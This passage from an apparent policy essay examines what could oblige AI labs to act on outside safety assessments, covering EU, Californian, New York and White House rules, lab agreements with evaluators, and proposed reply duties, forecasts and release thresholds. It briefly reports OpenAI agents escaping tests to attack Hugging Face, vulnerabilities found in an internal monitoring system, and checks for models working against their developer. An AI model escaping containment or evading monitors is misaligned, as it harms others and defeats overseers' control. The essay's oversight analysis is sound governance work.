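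But penalties can make defensiveness worse. A manager who could lose her job over a bad forecast has a strong reason to hide the first sign that it was wrong. The bonus in Gujarat avoided this problem because it depended on whether the auditor's reading matched the engineers', so an auditor lost nothing by accurately reporting high pollution. Similarly, American law bars the use of the NTSB's conclusions as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so an airline has less to fear from helping the board find out what went wrong.

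A remedy may accomplish nothing if it addresses the wrong cause. An uplift based on past aircraft programs might have improved Boeing's budget for the MAX, but the FAA still would not have learned of the simulator result. A duty to answer would not have helped either, because nobody outside Boeing knew enough to ask about the result. If the FAA had had enough engineers to choose some of Boeing's tests at random and repeat them, they might have discovered how slowly a pilot could react.

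## What could oblige an AI lab to act on an outside assessment?

A rule can require a lab to let outsiders assess its models, publish their findings, respond to them or act on them. Most rules and promises covering AI labs in late 2026 dealt with the assessment, and very few specified what the lab had to do afterward.

### European law

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce their "systemic risks", meaning harm on a very large scale. The Act doesn't require an outsider to do the evaluating. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) fills in the details in a chapter on safety and security. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the chapter's chairs describe the code as a voluntary way to comply with the Act. A company that doesn't sign must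 still show that it complies in some other way. Meta declined to sign in 2025.

Signatories to the Code of Practice must have independent external evaluators test their models. The drafters discussed dropping this requirement, according to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025), but kept it. According to the reference article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company can skip the outside test if its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. The second exemption could matter a lot, because only a handful of organizations can do this work and each new model adds to their load.

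According to the law firm BCLP, a signatory sends the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks and the measures against them before putting the model on the market. The company has to justify going ahead, but it doesn't have to answer the outside evaluator point by point. It publishes a summary only if doing so helps to assess or reduce the risks. Because the deadline depends on market release, a company might not have to send a report for a model that only its own staff use, which was Anthropic's plan for Model 2 in August 2026.

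The Commission has much stronger powers than any evaluator. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can order the company to reduce that risk. It can also restrict a model's sale, have the model withdrawn, and fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An outside finding can therefore lead to an order in Europe, but only after the Commission has taken it up. The code gives an evaluator chosen by a lab no power to stop anything, even if the evaluator reports a serious danger.

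### American laws and pledges

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that includes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When a developer releases a new model, it must also publish to what extent outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments. A developer could apparently comply by reporting that none did. An earlier draft would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that provision.

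SB 53 is stricter about promises that developers have already made. A large developer has to follow its own framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a company's framework promised to hold back a model until an outside evaluator had finished, California could penalize the company for releasing the model early. The threat of a penalty makes promises more reliable, but it also gives companies a reason to make fewer of them. A company can also delete a promise it has already made, as long as it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days.

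Neither California nor New York requires a developer to respond to an outside assessment. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. Under the amendments she agreed on with legislators, it resembles California's law but has a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents and creates a state office to oversee developers.

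The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the signers promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text leaves open the possibility of making these steps law later.

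The accord had no deadlines until December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company has now agreed to hire an auditor by December 31 and to have minimum internal standards for its technical controls by January 31, 2027. Each will also "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then. The pledges remain voluntary, and they set no deadline for the auditors' results.

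An audit of controls is also narrower than an assessment of whether a model is dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI's monitoring did not cover the tests from which its agents escaped to attack Hugging Face. An auditor who checked only the monitors that were running might have found that they all worked.

The US government also tests models. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, according to the center's parent agency, NIST. Developers often gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which makes dangerous abilities easier to find. NIST described the results as driving "voluntary product improvements". Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the administration completed a broader evaluation framework in August but would not disclose its contents. Under the president's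 executive order, quoted in Fortune (2026), the framework is not a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The government can therefore tell a company that its model is dangerous, but this framework gives it no power to block the release.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has long provided for outside opinions. In the October 2024 version, the company promised to seek comments from outside experts on its safety assessments, but its chief executive and responsible scaling officer made the final decision. The February 2026 version added outside reviews of risk reports in some circumstances. The employee-like access that Anthropic announced for METR that October is a promise to inform evaluators, and the company could keep it while rejecting all their recommendations.

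The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for third-party tests when the company thinks a release warrants deeper testing and such tests are available and feasible. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leaders decide. OpenAI has described outside evaluations as a supplement to the ones it runs under this framework.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the agreements OpenAI signed on November 16, 2026, with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error, and will set its own priorities for that work. A team of six from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI checking four claims, including that training did not reward models for working against their developer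 and that OpenAI could detect reasoning behind such behavior. These claims begin to address Cotra's complaint that companies make few standardized claims for an auditor to verify.

One of Apollo's terms comes close to obliging OpenAI to reply. Apollo can't publish something it learned only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines, the information stays private, but Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

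Mowshowitz thinks these agreements plausibly fulfill the White House accord, but not Sam Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's employee-level access. He hopes OpenAI will use the pilot as a step toward the access Altman pledged. Until then, the pilot shows how a company can narrow a promise when nobody else has the authority to interpret it.

| Source of the duty | Outside assessment | Publication | Reply | Action |
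|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU law and code | Required of signatories, with two exemptions | Summary, where it helps to address the risk | Justification to the AI Office | The Commission can order it |
| California | Optional, but the company must disclose its use | The company's own account | None | The company must follow its own framework |
| New York, from 2027 | Much like California | Much like California | None | Much like California |
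| White House accord | Promised | None stated | Board committee evaluates the report | None stated |
| Anthropic's terms with METR | Promised | By METR, with redactions | None stated | None stated |
| OpenAI's terms with Apollo | Promised for four months | By Apollo, with redactions | OpenAI confirms or declines to confirm what staff said | None stated |

### A written reply to every finding

The easiest obligation to add would be a duty to reply, like the one that recipients of NTSB recommendations have. The evaluator would number its findings, and the lab would have a fixed time, perhaps 90 days, to accept or reject each one and give reasons. The evaluator would then record whether it found each answer adequate.

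OpenAI did much of this voluntarily for gpt-oss, when it gave METR its reasons for each recommendation it declined. A formal duty might have made a difference for Claude Opus 4, where Anthropic's reply to Apollo did not address the advice about internal use. Numbering the findings would have made that omission obvious.

A lab could fairly object that reviewers would send it too many minor suggestions. The duty to reply could cover only findings that the evaluator marks as urgent. For gpt-oss, that would have meant 12 replies instead of 22. Evaluators might start marking everything as urgent, so a cap on urgent findings would also help.

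Some replies would be dangerous to publish. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and had found several new vulnerabilities. A public list of the ones OpenAI had decided not to fix would help anyone who wanted to exploit them. Researchers who find a flaw in a company's software customarily report it privately, then publish it once the company has fixed it or a deadline has passed. A lab could likewise reply in confidence at first and give a regulator a copy.

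As with the NTSB's recommendations, a lab could still agree to a change and put it off for years, so somebody would have to check later whether it had made the change.

### Forecasts recorded before the test

Before an outsider tests its model, a lab could also write down what result it expects and how it would respond to each possible result. The evaluator would record its own forecast separately. Outside observers would then have the lab's estimate from before it heard the evaluator's, which they usually lack for firms.

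Suppose a lab estimates a 10 percent chance that its model can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack unaided. An evaluator tests the model and estimates 60 percent, and the lab then revises its own estimate to 25 percent. The lab has moved 15 points across a 50-point gap, which is a weight of advice of 0.3, but a single case can't show whether that is too low.

Twenty cases could show reasonably well whether a lab's odds are right. If a lab gives a 10 percent chance to each of 20 separate dangerous results, about two should occur. The chance that five or more occur is only 4 percent if the lab is right, but 76 percent if the true chance of each is 30 percent. The results have to be fairly independent, though, and 20 questions about one model might all depend on the same hidden ability.

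Asking the same questions at regular intervals would help build such a record. METR has proposed three kinds of assessment for developers: whether training may be hiding evidence of worse misalignment, whether a developer's internal agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up research. A lab that forecast two or three measurable results for each would have 20 forecasts after three or four rounds.

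A lab can record a forecast with little effort, and without revealing it early, by publishing its cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text that is practically impossible to match with a different text. When the lab later releases the forecast, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the text is unchanged.

A lab's lawyers may worry more about a written forecast than its engineers do. If a lab records a 5 percent chance of a serious accident and the accident happens, a plaintiff will ask why it went ahead. Labs will therefore probably write vaguer forecasts, or none. Legislators could bar plaintiffs from using these records in damages suits, as American law already does for the NTSB's conclusions. But this would also protect a lab that knew about a danger and carelessly ignored it, so the protection should probably not cover the lab's decision to proceed.

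### A common fund for evaluators

In Gujarat, false reports fell sharply when plants no longer chose and paid their auditors, and engineers repeated some of the auditors' readings. A similar system for AI would charge each developer a fee, perhaps in proportion to the computing power it uses for training. An independent body would assign evaluators and pay them a fixed amount, and a second evaluator would repeat part of the work.

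METR already avoids payment from developers, and it reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. A common fund would therefore change less for METR than for evaluators that sell their services to labs, but having someone other than the labs assign evaluators would still matter for METR. Anthropic and OpenAI now decide which evaluators to let in, so an evaluator that is too harsh with one lab may struggle to get access to another.

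Goodfire's role at OpenAI shows why it matters who selects the evaluator. Its researchers will study what happens inside OpenAI's models during training and share their findings mainly with OpenAI's staff. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Such work may make OpenAI's models safer, but a body assigning evaluators would probably not count it as an independent assessment.

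Cost is a weak objection to the fund. METR's autumn investigation of Anthropic took roughly half a person-year. Even at $1 million per person-year, that would be about $500,000, which is trivial for a company that trains frontier models. The lab's own time may cost more, since Anthropic once said that working with METR required significant scientific and engineering support from its staff.

The shortage of evaluators is harder to solve. SE Gyges argues that METR has too few staff to be a meaningful check even on Anthropic alone. If only three organizations can do the work, assigning them at random doesn't achieve much. A fund could pay to train more evaluators, but this would take years, and many of the best-qualified applicants would come from the labs.

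Evaluators who used to work at AI labs might also hope to go back. The usual remedy for this conflict of interest is to change evaluators regularly, but Gujarat's old rules already barred auditors from auditing the same plant after three years, and the audits were still unreliable. A waiting period before evaluators can take a job at a lab they have assessed would address the motive more directly, but it would also discourage some good people from becoming evaluators.

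More evaluators mean more people who can leak a lab's secrets. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. Attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believed they had not reached any sensitive information. If each of ten evaluators had a 2 percent chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one would be about 18 percent (1 − 0.98¹⁰). Evaluators who work only on the lab's own computers hold less information that an attacker could steal, but they could still reveal what they saw.

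### Reports that reach the board

Warnings at both NASA and OpenAI failed to reach the people in charge. The White House accord addresses this problem by sending auditors' reports to a board committee.

It would work better if the evaluator sent its full report directly to the committee at the same time as to management. If the committee received only a summary, the staff whose work the evaluator criticized could leave the criticism out. The committee could also be required to record what it decided and why, so that its members couldn't say after a disaster that nobody had told them.

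Board members may know too little about AI to judge a technical dispute, and they answer to shareholders, who may lose money if a model is late. A board committee could therefore read a serious warning and approve the release anyway. Directors who receive a report have one less excuse for inaction, but no new reason to want a delay. Legal liability might give them a reason, though it could also lead a company's lawyers to press evaluators for milder wording before the report reached the board.

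### Release that depends on an outsider

Labs would have to act on an assessment if they needed an outsider's approval before releasing a model or using it widely inside the company. This is the most demanding of the proposals, and a mistake by the evaluator would have the most serious consequences under it.

Such a rule would have required Apollo to test the later version of Claude Opus 4 before Anthropic released it. Apollo might have confirmed in a few weeks that the fault was fixed. Without that test, the public had to rely on Anthropic's statement that it was.

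Evaluators would block some safe models. Suppose that 10 of 200 models are dangerous, and that an evaluator correctly flags 90 percent of those but also flags 10 percent of the safe ones. It would flag 9 dangerous models and 19 safe ones, so about two-thirds of the blocked models would be safe. If a second evaluator with the same accuracy independently retested the flagged models, and only those flagged by both stayed blocked, about 8 dangerous models and 2 safe ones would remain. The retest would release about 17 safe models and one dangerous one. It would help much less if both evaluators used the same tests, because they would share many errors.

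An evaluator with a veto might also become too cautious. People would blame it if it approved a model that caused harm, but few would notice the benefits lost when it blocked a safe one. A lab should therefore be able to appeal to a regulator that has to consider both the possible harms and the lost benefits. A time limit would keep evaluators from causing long delays. For example, the lab could release the model after 30 days unless the evaluator had named a specific danger. The limit has to start when the lab provides the access the evaluator needs, or the lab could withhold access until the time ran out.

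Controls on release alone would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during testing. A rule that covered internal use would have to apply to stages of development, such as giving a model to all staff. Many more decisions would have to wait for an outside assessment. A lab might reasonably accept this for its few most capable models but not for every routine update.

### A threshold of 2 and an estimate of 1.9

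A rule that requires action at a threshold also has to specify what happens when nobody knows whether the lab has crossed it. METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If a rule required new precautions at a factor of 2, whatever the cause of the acceleration, and was based only on the point estimate, it would not require them here. It would give the same result if the interval ran from 1.85 to 1.95, when the lab would almost certainly be below the threshold.

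A better rule would use the probability that the true factor is above 2. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the factor follows a bell curve, is a natural choice for a ratio. A 95 percent interval spans 2 × 1.96 = 3.92 standard deviations, so the standard deviation of the logarithm is

ln(2.8/1.5) / 3.92 = 0.624 / 3.92 = 0.159

If the median is 1.9, the threshold of 2 is ln(2/1.9)/0.159 = 0.32 standard deviations above it. About 37 percent of the distribution is above the threshold.

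But this curve has a 95 percent interval of 1.4 to 2.6, while METR published an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which extends further above 1.9 than below it, even on a logarithmic scale. A lognormal curve can match METR's interval only if its median is the geometric midpoint, √(1.5 × 2.8), or about 2.05. That raises the chance that the factor is above 2 to 56 percent. A compromise that keeps the median at 1.9 but uses a wider spread above it than below gives about 40 percent.

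The same published estimate therefore supports a figure of 37 percent or 56 percent, depending on a technical choice that few readers would notice. (A confidence interval is also not strictly a statement about where the true value probably lies. Reading it that way assumes that nobody had good reason beforehand to expect a particular answer.) The choice matters only for some rules:

| Act when the chance of exceeding 2 reaches | Lowest median that triggers action | With a median of 1.9 | With a median of 2.05 |
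|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.63 | Act | Act |
| 25% | 1.80 | Act | Act |
| 50% | 2.00 | Don't act | Act |
| 95% | 2.60 | Don't act | Don't act |

The third column uses the 37 percent figure, and the second assumes the same spread of 0.159. A lab and its evaluator could argue for weeks about the median under the 50 percent rule, but the other three rules give the same answer whichever median they use.

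A lab should take precautions when the probability *p* that it has crossed the threshold is greater than *C*/*L*, where *C* is the cost of the precautions and *L* is the harm they would prevent if it has crossed. Acting costs *C* either way, while not acting leads to an expected harm of *pL*. If the precautions would prevent ten times as much harm as they cost, the lab should act once *p* passes 10 percent. Waiting for 50 percent makes sense only if they would prevent no more than twice as much harm as they cost, and waiting for 95 percent only if the harm they would prevent barely exceeds their cost.

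The probability at which a rule requires precautions also affects how much evidence a lab wants outsiders to have. Suppose redactions double the spread of an outsider's estimate, from 0.159 to 0.318, while its median stays at 1.9. The chance that the factor is above 2 rises from 37 to 44 percent. If the rule requires precautions at 40 percent, the lab could avoid them by releasing evidence that narrows the range. If the rule requires them only at 95 percent and the median is 2.7, the lab would instead gain by keeping outsiders uncertain, because the wider spread lowers the chance from 97 to 83 percent.

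A lab could attach different duties to different probabilities. At 10 percent it might have to collect better data and tell its board, at 25 percent inform a regulator and prepare the precautions, and at 50 percent put them into effect. It would need to choose in advance the baseline, the shape of the distribution, and the person who does the calculation.
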